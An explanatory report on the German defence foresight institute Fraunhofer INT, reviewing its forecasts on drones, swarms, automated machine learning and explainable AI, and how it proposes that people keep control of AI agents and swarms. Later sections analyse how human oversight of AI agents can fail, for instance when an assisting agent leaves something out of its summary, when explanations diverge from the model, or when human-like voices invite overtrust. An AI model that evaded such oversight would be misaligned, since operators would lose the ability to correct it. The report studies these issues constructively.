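# Fraunhofer INT on military AI and autonomous systems

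## What is Fraunhofer INT, and how does it assess technology for the Bundeswehr?

The Fraunhofer Institute for Technological Trend Analysis (INT) is a German research body in Euskirchen, near Bonn. It studies where science and technology are heading and advises the Federal Ministry of Defence on what this means for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The many subjects it follows include artificial intelligence (AI), unmanned vehicles and aircraft, batteries, small nuclear reactors and synthetic biology. Until the end of 2025, INT was a separate institute within the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organisation for applied research. It is now a department of another Fraunhofer institute, FKIE, which works on communication, information processing and ergonomics.

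### History and merger

Fraunhofer INT grew out of a working group at Kiel University that studied the effects of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, according to a press release for its fiftieth anniversary (Fraunhofer INT, 2024). The group became part of an institute for radiation protection, which opened a department for "trend analyses and forecasts" to support the defence ministry. In 1974 the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft took in the institute under its present name, and the ministry began to fund it permanently.

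Both lines of work continued in 2024, when INT employed 147 people, 78 of them scientists, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*. One scientific department tested how electronics withstand radiation and strong electromagnetic fields, work that extends to disabling drones with microwaves. The other did foresight, and most of the assessments of AI come from that department.

In April 2024 the executive board of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft decided to merge INT into FKIE. In FKIE's press release on the decision, *Gemeinsam in die Zukunft* (2024), Fraunhofer president Holger Hanselka defended the merger for both research strategy and business reasons. FKIE's director Peter Martini said that the two institutes' defence topics would combine well and that he wanted to expand civilian contract research together with INT. The merger was to take effect on 1 January 2026, and INT expected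 to keep its site, staff and fields of research.

The merger went ahead. Fraunhofer FKIE's web page *Innovation Research and Technology Foresight*, as it stood in November 2026, lists INT as a department of FKIE with five research groups. One continues the foresight work for the defence ministry, two advise companies and civilian public bodies, a fourth develops INT's literature database, and the fifth works on methods and manages ties with universities. None of the five groups covers the radiation research.

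The department also belongs to several working groups of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The one closest to military AI is SAS-200, "AI tools for Operational Planning". Another studies how societies across the alliance view emerging technologies. FKIE gives only the names of these groups and does not describe INT's contributions or the groups' findings.

### Why the ministry wants forecasts

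INT's foresight unit has three main clients: the defence ministry, the Bundeswehr Planning Office, and the procurement office BAAINBw, which equips the Bundeswehr and keeps its equipment in service. According to *Defense Technology Foresight*, Fraunhofer INT's web page about the unit, its work is needed because defence equipment can take years or decades to develop and buy, yet must still be state of the art when it arrives. If a vehicle takes fifteen years from first requirement to delivery, whoever writes the requirement has to guess which sensors and software will exist towards the end of that period, and any research the vehicle depends on has to start early.

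The other remedy is to shorten the wait. In its annual report on defence research, the Bundeswehr (2025) calls for shorter innovation cycles and for turning research results into military capabilities quickly. Foresight can help only if someone in the ministry acts on it soon after receiving it.

### From scanning to recommendation

INT assumes that basic research usually precedes technological innovation, so its staff look for unusually active fields of research and try to project how they will develop. *Business Unit Defense Technology Foresight*, an undated Fraunhofer INT brochure, describes a directed search for material on known themes and an undirected search for themes nobody has yet asked about. Both draw on a set of "key sources", which INT chooses broadly enough that it should not miss any significant development.

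INT's analysts use the institute's own software, KATI (Knowledge Analytics for Technology and Innovation), to find the key publications in an unfamiliar field, see which institutions are active there and spot possible new applications. KATI held the metadata of almost 60 million scientific publications in 2017 and was due to pass 80 million in 2024, according to Fraunhofer INT's *Annual Report 2023*. BAAINBw has helped fund the research behind KATI. Analysts have also tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting search queries and summarising papers. The models did less well at interpreting charts.

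The next step is choosing topics, and the clients take part. In December 2019 the ministry, BAAINBw and the Planning Office met at INT for a workshop on the topics for 2020, according to the calendar in Fraunhofer INT's *Jahresbericht 2019*.

AI is hard to cover in a programme that plans its topics by the year. KATI counted more than 7,300 publications on ChatGPT in the two years after its release in November 2022, and the yearly number more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Fraunhofer INT estimates that scientific output as a whole takes 15 to 18 years to double. The ChatGPT figures show how much can change between one topic workshop and the next. They don't show whether INT could have foreseen language models, because papers about ChatGPT could hardly have appeared before its release.

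Once a topic is on the list, most of the effort goes into studying the current state of the field. Fraunhofer INT's *Jahresbericht 2022* describes this stage most fully. Before projecting anything, the analysts have to understand the field's basic concepts, main open questions, obstacles and dependence on other fields. They then estimate how fast it is moving, which varies widely between fields, and consider demand, possible business models and the main players. Sometimes they add expert surveys such as the Delphi method, in which specialists answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers.

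A technology may mature quickly and still matter little to an army, so INT assesses each result again for its use in defence equipment and military capabilities, taking national priorities into account. This assessment draws on workshops with military users, including the Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, a table-top game for judging how useful a new technology would be.

An in-depth analysis ends with the consequences and with recommendations, mostly about which research the ministry should plan. INT considers correcting unrealistic expectations part of its job. Colleagues at the institute review the drafts in several stages. In its descriptions of the method, INT does not say how often earlier forecasts came true.

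### The Defense Technologies Forecast

The main product of this work is the Defense Technologies Forecast (in German, *Wehrtechnische Vorausschau*), a set of short studies that INT delivers to the ministry in quarterly instalments. It generally covers 13 topics a year. INT discussed the results and recommendations with the ministry, BAAINBw, the Planning Office and the armed services twice a year, at least in 2019. The Federal Criminal Police Office, the federal office for civil protection and the federal institute for materials research received a separate version. The Dutch army received the Forecast through an agreement with the ministry.

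Fraunhofer INT's *Defense Technologies Forecast*, a public summary of the 2023 edition, names all 13 topics. Four of them concern AI or autonomy.

| Kind of study | On AI or autonomy | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Single technologies (9) | Automated machine learning; neurosymbolic AI | Active muon radiography; metal-air batteries; MXenes (two-dimensional materials); small modular reactors; 3D graphene; bio-hydrogen; wing-in-ground-effect boats |
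| Visions of the future (2) | AI in unmanned mobile systems | Future space domain |
| Updates of earlier studies (2) | Kinodynamic motion planning | Electronic skin |

Automated machine learning uses software for model-building steps that experts otherwise do by hand. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules and logic. Kinodynamic motion planning finds a path that accounts for the forces acting on a robot as well as the obstacles around it.

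While INT's studies of single technologies start with the research and look for possible uses, its visions start with a future system or setting and work back to the technologies it would need and how mature they are. The vision here starts with unmanned vehicles that carry out complex missions by themselves on a real battlefield. The updates reassess earlier topics where research has advanced. For example, INT first covered electronic skin in 2016 and judged that seven years of progress called for a new assessment.

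### What the public can read

The full studies go to the ministry and the other recipients, while outsiders see only parts of them. The web summary of the 2023 edition describes three of the 13 topics, including only one of the four on AI or autonomy, the vision of unmanned systems. Its single paragraph on that topic defines the goal and the difficulty of the battlefield but gives no date, estimate of maturity or advice.

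The 2023 annual report gives a little more detail. It presents 20 technologies as a "galaxy", including all four AI topics, and explains each in a few lines. These explanations mostly leave out the military purpose, however. For example, Fraunhofer INT gives "autonomous mobility" as the application of AI in unmanned mobile systems.

INT's longest public series is its monthly column on new technologies in the defence magazine *Europäische Sicherheit & Technik*. Each column fills about a page, carries the author's name and draws on the same scanning as the Forecast. In 2022 INT collected more than 130 columns from 2009 to 2021 in a book, with a one-sentence core message before each. The columns are the best evidence of what INT expected of a technology and when. But INT writes them for a general military readership, and the columnists have no reason to repeat the recommendations that the ministry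 paid for.

Judging by their titles, one of the 53 publications listed in INT's 2019 annual report is about AI. It is a column by Sonja Grigoleit on natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers, and one of 11 magazine columns that year. No title mentions autonomy or unmanned systems. Many of the publications are physics papers and conference posters from the institute's radiation work. The report lists most talks separately, and some of them covered these subjects. INT's director, Michael Lauster, spoke on trends in future unmanned systems at an industry conference in Bonn in June 2019, and a colleague gave an internal seminar on automation, autonomous vehicles and AI.

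The same count is not possible for 2023 and 2024, because the annual reports for those years only link to a list of publications. AI and autonomy account for four of the 13 topics in the 2023 Forecast, a much larger share than in the 2019 columns. Part of the difference may be due to what INT keeps for its client. But interest in AI also grew sharply in the four years between the two figures, and a single year of columns is a small sample.

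### How independent is the advice?

INT calls the studies in the Forecast "interest-independent" and describes itself as an "independent, neutral facilitator" between planners, military users and researchers. These claims have some basis. Unlike the manufacturers who also give the ministry forecasts, INT's foresight unit has no weapons or vehicles to sell. It works under long contracts, one from 2017 to 2022 and then another for four years, so it need not lose the next commission over a single unwelcome study. Its client has also asked it to correct the client's own unrealistic expectations, which at least invites disagreement.

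INT plainly could not have carried on in its existing form without money from the defence ministry, although the published accounts do not separate out the ministry's share. In 2024 INT had a budget of €20.5 million, of which €13.4 million was base funding and €7.1 million came from contract research. The base funding combines defence ministry money, tied to an agreed research programme, with federal and state money that the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft distributes by performance. Fraunhofer INT stated that the ministry was also its largest client in 2019. In 2018 INT's managers set the goal of becoming as firmly established with the civilian research ministry as with the defence ministry.

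The ties are personal as well as financial. In 2019 the institute's advisory board of trustees included officials from the ministry and BAAINBw and a representative of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. By 2024 the ministry was still listed, but Rheinmetall was not. Lauster sat on the ministry's steering board for research and technology and on its working group for research strategy. Under the 2017 contract, INT also compiled the ministry's annual report on defence research.

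None of this shows that INT shades its findings. The ministry's influence is easiest to see in the choice of topics, and a client may fairly decide what it wants to know about. INT's ties to other Fraunhofer institutes may be a more serious problem. INT recommends which research the ministry should plan, and other Fraunhofer institutes, including FKIE, do defence research for the ministry. Since the merger, the people who make the recommendations work for an institute that could gain from them. A sober assessment of a technology that FKIE wanted to develop would be good evidence of independence, but INT leaves the Forecast's recommendations out of its public summaries.

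## What did INT expect of unmanned systems and AI, and was it right?

INT's researchers seldom put dates on their public forecasts about robots and AI. They explain how a technology works and how far research has come, then often close with a phrase such as "in a few years". This makes several forecasts hard to call right or wrong. The technical judgements behind them are easier to check, especially against the war in Ukraine.

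### Motion planning, 2014

INT engineer Guido Huppertz gave the clearest date in a 2014 Fraunhofer INT column on kinodynamic motion planning. Such a planner must avoid obstacles and stay within the highest speeds and accelerations the vehicle can physically manage. Ideally, it finds the fastest path on which the vehicle only just stays under control.

The highest speed at which a car can take a level bend is √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient of the road, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 71 km/h with a coefficient of 0.8, which is plausible for dry asphalt, and about 25 km/h on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The car has to estimate the coefficient from its sensors before it reaches the bend, and Huppertz noted that a strip of leaves or a little grit can matter.

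He still counted the field as basic research. Prototypes on American racetracks had come close to human driving, but under controlled conditions. He expected ordinary cars to have these abilities no earlier than about 2025, and at first only in certain settings such as motorways.

In 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling cars in Germany that could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. This fits the expectation that motorways would come first, but it supports only part of the forecast, because slow traffic hardly tests how a car handles at the limit of its grip. INT has not published its 2023 update on motion planning.

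### Robot swarms, 2016

Huppertz wrote in a column for Fraunhofer INT (2016) that engineers had kept running into limits when they tried to make single robots smarter and more flexible, so many were now studying swarms, groups of robots that achieve more by cooperating.

By his definition, a swarm has no hierarchy. No central system plans tasks and routes or gives orders, and each robot decides what to do next by following rules in its own software. How tasks are divided depends on which robots are in the group. When a swarm moves supplies, for example, long-range robots take on different jobs from those that carry heavier loads over shorter distances.

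The robots can coordinate explicitly, by sending messages, or implicitly, by drawing conclusions from what they observe. Huppertz's example of implicit communication is a loading robot that starts work when it detects an arriving transporter. To divide up tasks, robots often hold something like an auction, which requires explicit messages. In a simple version, each robot announces how much effort a task would take it, and the lowest bidder gets the task.

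Huppertz separated two aims of this research. A swarm must above all run stably and reach its goal. Researchers would also like it to be efficient, for instance by keeping the total distance travelled as short as possible. An invented example shows how a swarm can manage the one without the other. Two robots must each take one of two tasks, at these distances:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
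| Robot A | 2 km | 5 km |
| Robot B | 3 km | 9 km |

If they auction task 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 2 km against B's 3 km. B then has to take task 2, and together they travel 11 km. The auction works in that both tasks get done and the robots never compete for the same one. But they would travel only 8 km if B took task 1 and A took task 2. The auction doesn't find this assignment because A's bid for task 1 doesn't include B's distance from task 2.

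Auctioning task 2 first would produce the 8 km solution, but the robots cannot determine this without comparing all four distances. They could exchange all four, but this would require more radio traffic, which an enemy can jam. A central planner could also find the best split, but then the group would no longer be a swarm in Huppertz's sense.

According to Huppertz, users can match the number of robots in a swarm to the size of the task, and losing a few does little harm. The robots can be simple, and therefore cheap and quick to build, so an army might accept losing them on very dangerous missions. But he also said that swarms were technically complex and would need time, and that each robot would need a fairly high degree of autonomy so that an operator could lead the group without steering every member. He still thought the first civilian and military uses could arrive "in a few years".

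Ten years later, cheap, expendable drones are used throughout the war in Ukraine, but most of them do not coordinate. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article for the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, Artem Veselov reports that Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month and sends hundreds in some raids. The drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets among themselves. If 100 drones each have a different fixed target and defenders shoot down 30, those 30 targets are not hit, whereas a swarm could reassign the most important ones to the surviving drones. Huppertz was right about the appeal of cheap robots in large numbers, but armies have been able to use them that way without swarming.

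Good planning can also make up for a lack of coordination between drones. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian strategic bomber bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. The drones did not act as a swarm, and Veselov credits the attack's success to eighteen months of preparation.

Small groups of drones can coordinate with one another. Veselov's main example is Styx, a system made by the company Swarmer. An operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and attack among themselves, change their routes and adapt to losses. Veselov considers coordinating groups of three, eight or even 25 drones a real technical achievement, but still far from coordinating hundreds across a large battlefield.

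Fink and Westlake (2026) give a much bigger number in *NATO Drones*, writing that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They help develop such systems and so have an interest in presenting them as proven. They also do not say how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with one another.

Other recent systems control several drones at once but don't meet Huppertz's definition. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that one operator sends out as a group. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of starting to use them. But a single system calculates the routes for the whole group, so the planning is central.

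The company Auterion demonstrated something closer to a weapon on a farm in Maryland, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report. An operator divided the task between five drones by marking five spots on the image of an old tank, then pressed a button. The drones steered themselves over the last 200 metres and hit the tank with chalk charges.

Huppertz wrote that early uses "could" become reality "in a few years". Swarmer's missions began almost eight years after his column, which is longer than most people would take that phrase to mean. But Swarmer may not have been the first, and Huppertz wrote only "could", so his forecast is too loose to grade for small groups. Anyone who took it to mean large military swarms would have expected them far too early. *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua, still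 presented swarming as the next step for drones as late as November 2026.

### Drones modelled on animals, 2021

Vanessa Hollmann (2021) wrote for Fraunhofer INT about small drones that imitate birds, insects and other animals. These drones usually fly slowly and struggle with gusts, their batteries soon run out, and they are hard to control in complex manoeuvres. Engineers were borrowing solutions from nature, such as wing shapes that keep a small drone steady and the way insects navigate by sight, but the animals still performed better in most respects.

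Hollmann expected the market for drones that copy animals to keep growing but gave no figure or date. The boom in military drones since then does not show whether she was right, because her forecast was about this particular type. Her list of obstacles also leaves out enemy action, which is reasonable in a column mostly about civilian uses. In Ukraine, however, jamming has become a basic design problem, and the country's defence ministry advertises its cargo drones partly on their ability to fly without GPS.

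### Autonomous systems on the battlefield, 2023

For the 2023 Forecast, INT wrote a vision of AI in unmanned mobile systems that would be flexible enough for many uses. An enemy is central to this vision. In the only public summary, INT describes the battlefield as "open, dynamic and non-cooperative", with unexpected outside influences and uncertain, incomplete information, but does not explain the three adjectives.

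Roboticists generally call an environment open if it contains things the designers did not list in advance, and dynamic if it changes while the robot is deciding what to do. In a non-cooperative environment, nobody adapts to the robot's needs and some people may try to deceive it. A warehouse is easier in all three respects, because its operator can fix the floor plan, label the shelves and keep strangers out.

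A made-up case shows why incomplete information is such a problem. A drone sorts vehicles into hostile and harmless, and it classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Of 100 vehicles in the area, five are hostile. On average, the drone will classify 4.5 of the hostile vehicles and 9.5 of the harmless ones as hostile. So only about a third of the vehicles it classifies as hostile actually are, despite its 90% accuracy.

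To correct for this, the drone would need an estimate of how many hostile vehicles to expect, which it usually lacks in battle. The enemy can also change the odds by using decoys. Veselov reports that Russia mixes decoys without warheads into its drone raids so that Ukraine wastes time and ammunition on them. A second look may not help much, since a good decoy can fool the same sensor both times.

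In 2024 most unmanned systems fell far short of INT's vision. Thomas Hönig, a retired colonel, wrote in Behörden Spiegel's *Unbemannte Systeme* (2024), a German magazine issue on the subject, that they largely followed pre-programmed plans and could hardly react to unforeseen events or take on a broader range of missions.

Some of this has changed. Fink and Westlake describe drones that navigate, exchange information and divide up tasks even when an enemy jams satellite navigation or disrupts communications. But they caution that once communications fail, people have little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences. Ukraine's cargo drones fly most of their route autonomously, but an operator takes over for the last few minutes.

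The broad, flexible system that INT described has not arrived either. Teams at a 2026 robotics trial tested their unmanned vehicles and aircraft in reconnaissance, transport, and search and rescue as separate disciplines, according to *ELROB 2026*, a photo page from the German science news service idw. *Panzer ohne Personal* (von Dewitz, 2026), a report from that year's Eurosatory arms fair, describes companies working on autonomous support vehicles, some armed with a cannon, but judges that a battle without people is still some way off. Machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026), but people may still be steering many of them from somewhere safer.

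INT gave no date for its vision, so it can't be judged late. INT seems to have identified the right difficulty. Drones have become much better at navigating under jamming, but people still do most of the work of identifying targets and judging whether the information about them can be trusted.

### Automated machine learning, 2023

Dirk Thorleuchter's column on automated machine learning for Fraunhofer INT (2023) is about building AI models, whatever they are later used for. At the time, building a model could take several weeks to a few months from choosing the task, and it required both data analysis specialists and people who understood the subject. Automation was meant to speed up the specialists' work and let other people build models without them.

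Thorleuchter went through the process phase by phase and found that software developers and researchers had concentrated on two of them:

| Phase | State of automation in late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Framing the task | Almost no research; users had to do it themselves |
| Collecting data | Very limited; users supplied their own data |
| Preparing data | Little attention; software ignored knowledge of the subject |
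| Creating features (the properties a model learns from) | Only general ones, such as times, dates and addresses |
| Building the model | Far advanced |
| Evaluating the model | Included in existing products |
| Drawing recommendations | Almost no research; users had to do it themselves |

Model building includes choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Software can do this by training models with different combinations and comparing their errors. Some programs search systematically, while others keep the best combinations and vary them, roughly as evolution does. All of them need a score that a computer can calculate, and no such score exists for whether somebody has asked a useful question.

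Thorleuchter concluded that the available software was still far from automating the whole process, but gave no date for when it would. The best comparison comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, although it studies AI research and development more broadly.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) define as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models then had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for the best model had risen to 14 hours 30 minutes. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were still improving fast but getting harder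 to measure.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the doubling time. METR (2026) also warns that users cannot hand over every task shorter than the time horizon to a model, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

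Models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to framing the task than to the evaluation phase in Thorleuchter's list, where software measures how well a finished model does a given task. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

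The divide that Thorleuchter described in 2023 was still visible three years later, despite enormous progress on one side of it. His explanation seems incomplete. He blamed the delay on a lack of research into the neglected phases, but METR's results point to a more persistent cause. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show.

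Thorleuchter also did not discuss the general-purpose models that now do much of this work. He mentioned GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, but only as an example of what machine learning had produced. He surveyed specialised tools from cloud providers, data-analysis companies and universities, so a planner who followed only those tools would have missed the most important source of automation.

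### Forecasts too vague to score

Some INT columns describe the obstacles sensibly but give no usable forecast. Diana Freudendahl wrote for Fraunhofer INT (2018) that most soft robots, machines made of flexible materials, were prototypes at best, and that the hardest problem was a power supply that could bend and stretch with the robot. She thought a larger breakthrough in the mass market might take "some time". A few soft robots were already on sale, so the first product could not mark that breakthrough, and she did not say how many sales would count as one.

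In a column for Fraunhofer INT (2021), Baycan Yildirim expected realistic uses of microrobots, which measure a few centimetres at most, only in the "long term". Limited energy restricted their range, speed and payload. A battery with half the length, width and height has only an eighth of the volume. Engineers also could not simply shrink the parts of a larger robot, because interference would make the smaller parts perform worse. Yildirim's "long term" could mean ten years or thirty. Writing for Fraunhofer INT (2024), Klaus Ruhlig was no more specific about neurosymbolic AI, which he placed at a "relatively early" stage.

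Huppertz had room to include the missing dates. In 2014 he needed only one sentence to say roughly when ordinary cars would master difficult driving and where they would do it first. If he had written a similar sentence about swarms, with a number of drones and a year, readers could now judge whether he was right.

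## How does INT think people can keep control of these systems?

Guido Huppertz came closest to answering this question in a column on human-agent teaming for Fraunhofer INT (2022). He wrote that people who delegate more and more important tasks to software agents need new kinds of interface to keep "real control". These agents are programs that process information, derive decisions from it and start actions. Human-agent teaming means organising the work between agents and people so that they perform as well as a team of people would. Huppertz's military examples were decision support in command posts and the control of large numbers of unmanned systems.

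### How the agents work

Huppertz described agents whose software roughly follows the structure of the human brain. They have short-term and long-term memory and store several kinds of knowledge. The examples in this table are invented, for an agent that helps to plan supply runs:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Objects and how things are connected | The bridge carries up to 20 tonnes |
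| Procedural | Methods and sequences of steps | How to plan a detour |
| Episodic | What happened and when | Tuesday's detour failed because the ford was flooded |

An agent with all three can recognise an object, work out what it is for and recall when and why its use last failed. It learns by adjusting its long-term memory after new experiences.

Agents exchange messages in formal languages that resemble computer code and are quite different from the language models behind chatbots. Each message specifies its content and its speech act, meaning whether it is a question, an instruction or a statement. This matters for control because an operator who asks whether a truck can cross the bridge does not want the question treated as an order to cross. The agent also needs the speech act to infer what the sender intends or expects.

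Huppertz listed three rules for how agents behave towards their teammates. Honesty means that agents make only true statements and take on only commitments they can meet. Autonomy means that no agent may force another to perform a service. Commitment means that an agent must perform any service it has promised.

An agent can follow all three rules and still be wrong. If a decoy fools its sensor, it will honestly report a tank that isn't there. Huppertz also did not say who can release an agent from a promise. When an operator calls off a task, the agent has to stop, even if it has promised another agent to finish.

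### How much should the operator trust the agent?

According to Huppertz, a team of people and agents depends above all on trust, transparency and a shared awareness of the situation. An operator who trusts an agent too much may neglect to supervise it, while one who trusts it too little may keep intervening in tasks the agent does better than a person.

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and gets 90 of them right. Three operators supervise it in different ways:

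| What the operator reviews | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Only cases the agent flags as doubtful | 7 | 1 | 96 |
| Everything | 8 | 12 | 86 |

The operator who reviews everything fixes the most errors but gets the worst result. To do better than the unchecked agent, this operator would have to spoil fewer than eight of the 90 right decisions, or about 9%. That limit falls as the agent improves. If the agent got 99 decisions right and the operator still caught 80% of errors, a full review would help only if the operator spoiled fewer than about 0.8% of the right decisions.

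These totals count all errors equally, but in war some errors are worse than others. A commander may accept a dozen needlessly cancelled attacks to prevent one attack on an ambulance.

The result of 96 also requires at least seven of the ten errors to be among the flagged cases, but an agent fooled by a decoy may show no sign of doubt. If the operator fixed only two errors and still changed one right decision to a wrong one, the total would be 91, only one more than without review.

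Transparency is supposed to help the operator find the right level of trust. According to Huppertz, a suitable amount of it improves shared awareness of the situation and gives the operator a realistic idea of what the agent can do. He also described research that could work against this, in which researchers were giving agents regional accents, filler words and pauses so that users would no longer notice a difference from talking to a person. Human-like traits apparently affect how much people trust an agent and how quickly it can regain lost trust. But they are no evidence that the agent is accurate, and a pleasant voice could lead an operator to stop checking its output when checks are still needed.

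### Do people need agents to control machines?

Huppertz concluded that people will need artificial agents to have "effective control" over increasingly automated systems. As these systems become more autonomous, their decisions become more complex and operators need more explanation. Agents can select and explain what matters faster than a person could work through the raw data.

An agent that helps with oversight is itself an automated system that somebody has to oversee. If it leaves something important out of its summary, the operator may never find out. A second agent could check the first. If it caught 90% of errors, only one of the ten in the example would remain on average. But this works only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes, so they should not share training images or a camera.

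At some point people have to do the checking. They can test agents before using them, compare a sample of the agents' reports with the raw data, and keep practising the work without them. Huppertz called for developers and test users to work closely together, but he did not discuss leaving some tasks unautomated. His argument is convincing where events move too fast or produce too much data for people to handle. He shows that people will need agents there, but not that agents will be enough to give them control.

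### Leading a swarm

Keeping control is hardest with swarms. The operator leads the group rather than each robot, so Huppertz expected in his 2016 column for Fraunhofer INT that the machines would decide much more of what each robot does than they did at the time.

If each of 20 drones needs one decision a minute and a person takes 15 seconds to make it, the decisions add up to five minutes of work every minute. One operator could keep up with four drones at most, and only by doing nothing else. To lead all 20, the operator has to set the task and its limits beforehand and let the drones decide the rest.

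Huppertz noted that this raises legal and ethical questions similar to those about autonomous vehicles, but he did not go into them. The comparison helps in deciding who is liable when a machine causes harm. It is less useful for weapons, whose users intend to do harm and must decide whom they may attack. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research staff, explains that the law of armed conflict requires these users to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep force proportionate and take precautions. The paper treats swarms as a special case, along with weapons that lose their data link. Members of the Bundestag went further in a question to the government, describing swarms beyond significant human control as already foreseeable.

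### Explaining a neural network's results

Physicists and engineers at INT also looked for technical ways to make AI easier to supervise. Klaus Ruhlig wrote about explainable AI for INT (2021). In machine learning, a computer adjusts a model's parameters until its results fit a set of examples. Deep neural networks have so many parameters that people typically cannot understand what the network has learned, so experts call them black boxes. The branching rules of a decision tree are much easier to follow, but decision trees often give worse results. Ruhlig wrote that there seemed to be a general trade-off between how well a model performs and how easily people can explain it.

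Developers can use a transparent model from the start, such as a decision tree, or explain a black-box model afterwards. To explain a black-box model, they typically build a simpler model that imitates it. The black-box model still produces the results, and the simpler one provides the explanations. If the two agree in 95 of 100 cases, the explanation will be misleading in at least the other five, which may well be the unusual cases in which an operator most needs an explanation.

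Heatmaps, another method Ruhlig described, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If a network correctly identified a tank but the heatmap highlighted the churned mud behind it, a developer would learn that the network might fail on a paved road. An operator with ten seconds to decide would learn less, because a heatmap doesn't show why those parts of the image mattered.

Ruhlig thought research on explainability was at a relatively early stage. Researchers had not agreed on a formal definition of the term, and most explanations were meant for developers. He expected more of them to be for users and thought letting users ask questions was promising. His examples included tumour diagnosis, credit decisions and accidents with autonomous vehicles, but he did not mention weapons. Another Fraunhofer institute, IOSB, has worked with the sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT to study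 ethical principles, including explainability, in three uses of AI for military reconnaissance.

Chatbots have since made it normal to question an AI system in plain language. But a model's explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced it, and as of 2026 researchers still cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches a result.

The German defence ministry (BMVg) nevertheless requires explainability. Under its AI policy, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in force since April, users must be able to understand an AI system's results and, where necessary, check them in detail. The depth of explanation depends on the risk and on how much freedom people have to decide. For safety-critical uses, the system must record every decision path. These records can show which image and model version led to an attack, but they can't by themselves explain why the model mistook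 a truck for a rocket launcher.

### Rules that supervise the network

Ruhlig returned to the black-box problem in a column on neurosymbolic AI for Fraunhofer INT (2024). The symbolic part of such a system applies rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. From "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is a human", it can conclude that Socrates is mortal, and a person can follow each step. A system that combines this part with a neural network could learn from examples and still draw conclusions that people can check.

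The symbolic part could also supervise the network. Ruhlig's example was an autonomous vehicle that has to obey safety requirements to avoid accidents. In an armed drone, a rule could forbid attacks within 300 metres of a hospital, however certain the network was about its target. An operator could read this rule before the mission, which is impossible with a network's parameters.

Ruhlig also hoped for better protection against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make an AI system fail. For example, if a painted pattern makes a network classify a tank as a bus, a rule that buses do not drive across ploughed fields could expose the mistake. But rules only work with correct facts, so if the drone relies on the same network to recognise hospitals, an attacker who fools the network also disables the rule protecting them. A map with the hospital's position would be safer,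 as long as it is up to date and the drone can determine its own position.

According to Ruhlig, neurosymbolic AI was not ready for this in late 2024. Researchers were trying several ways of connecting the neural and symbolic parts, and none had become dominant. Existing systems were typically good at learning or at reasoning, but not both.

### What counts as human control?

Huppertz wrote of "real" and "effective" control without defining either. Neither he nor Ruhlig used the term "meaningful human control" in these columns, and INT does not appear to have defined it publicly elsewhere. The term refers to the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be responsible for it. According to Ethik und Militär's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems*, it concerns the degree, quality and intentionality of control, and affects who is accountable for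 what a machine does.

INT almost certainly knew the term "meaningful human control", which an article published by FCAS Forum (2019) described as a precondition for any responsible use of AI. But there was little agreement on what it meant in practice. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in killing, but no clarity about how to ensure this. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* criticizes the idea more sharply, for calming public debate while often leaving open what makes control meaningful.

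The Fraunhofer Group for Defence and Security (VVS), to which INT belonged, defined effective control in its May 2020 paper *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*. Under that definition, control is "effective" only if a person can understand and judge the entire situation. Simply answering yes or no to an AI system's proposal is not enough. O. Gabel of INT was one of ten named authors from eight institutes, and FKIE's director Peter Martini was one of the two editors. The paper gives the position of the whole group and does not show which passages Gabel wrote.

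Fraunhofer VVS wanted control to begin long before a battle. Developers, lawyers, ethicists and soldiers would first agree on rules in a language that both people and machines can process. Once the system was finished and its models would no longer change, an independent state body would test it. Before each mission, military staff would set its goals and limits, and during the mission the operator could ask why the system had proposed an attack.

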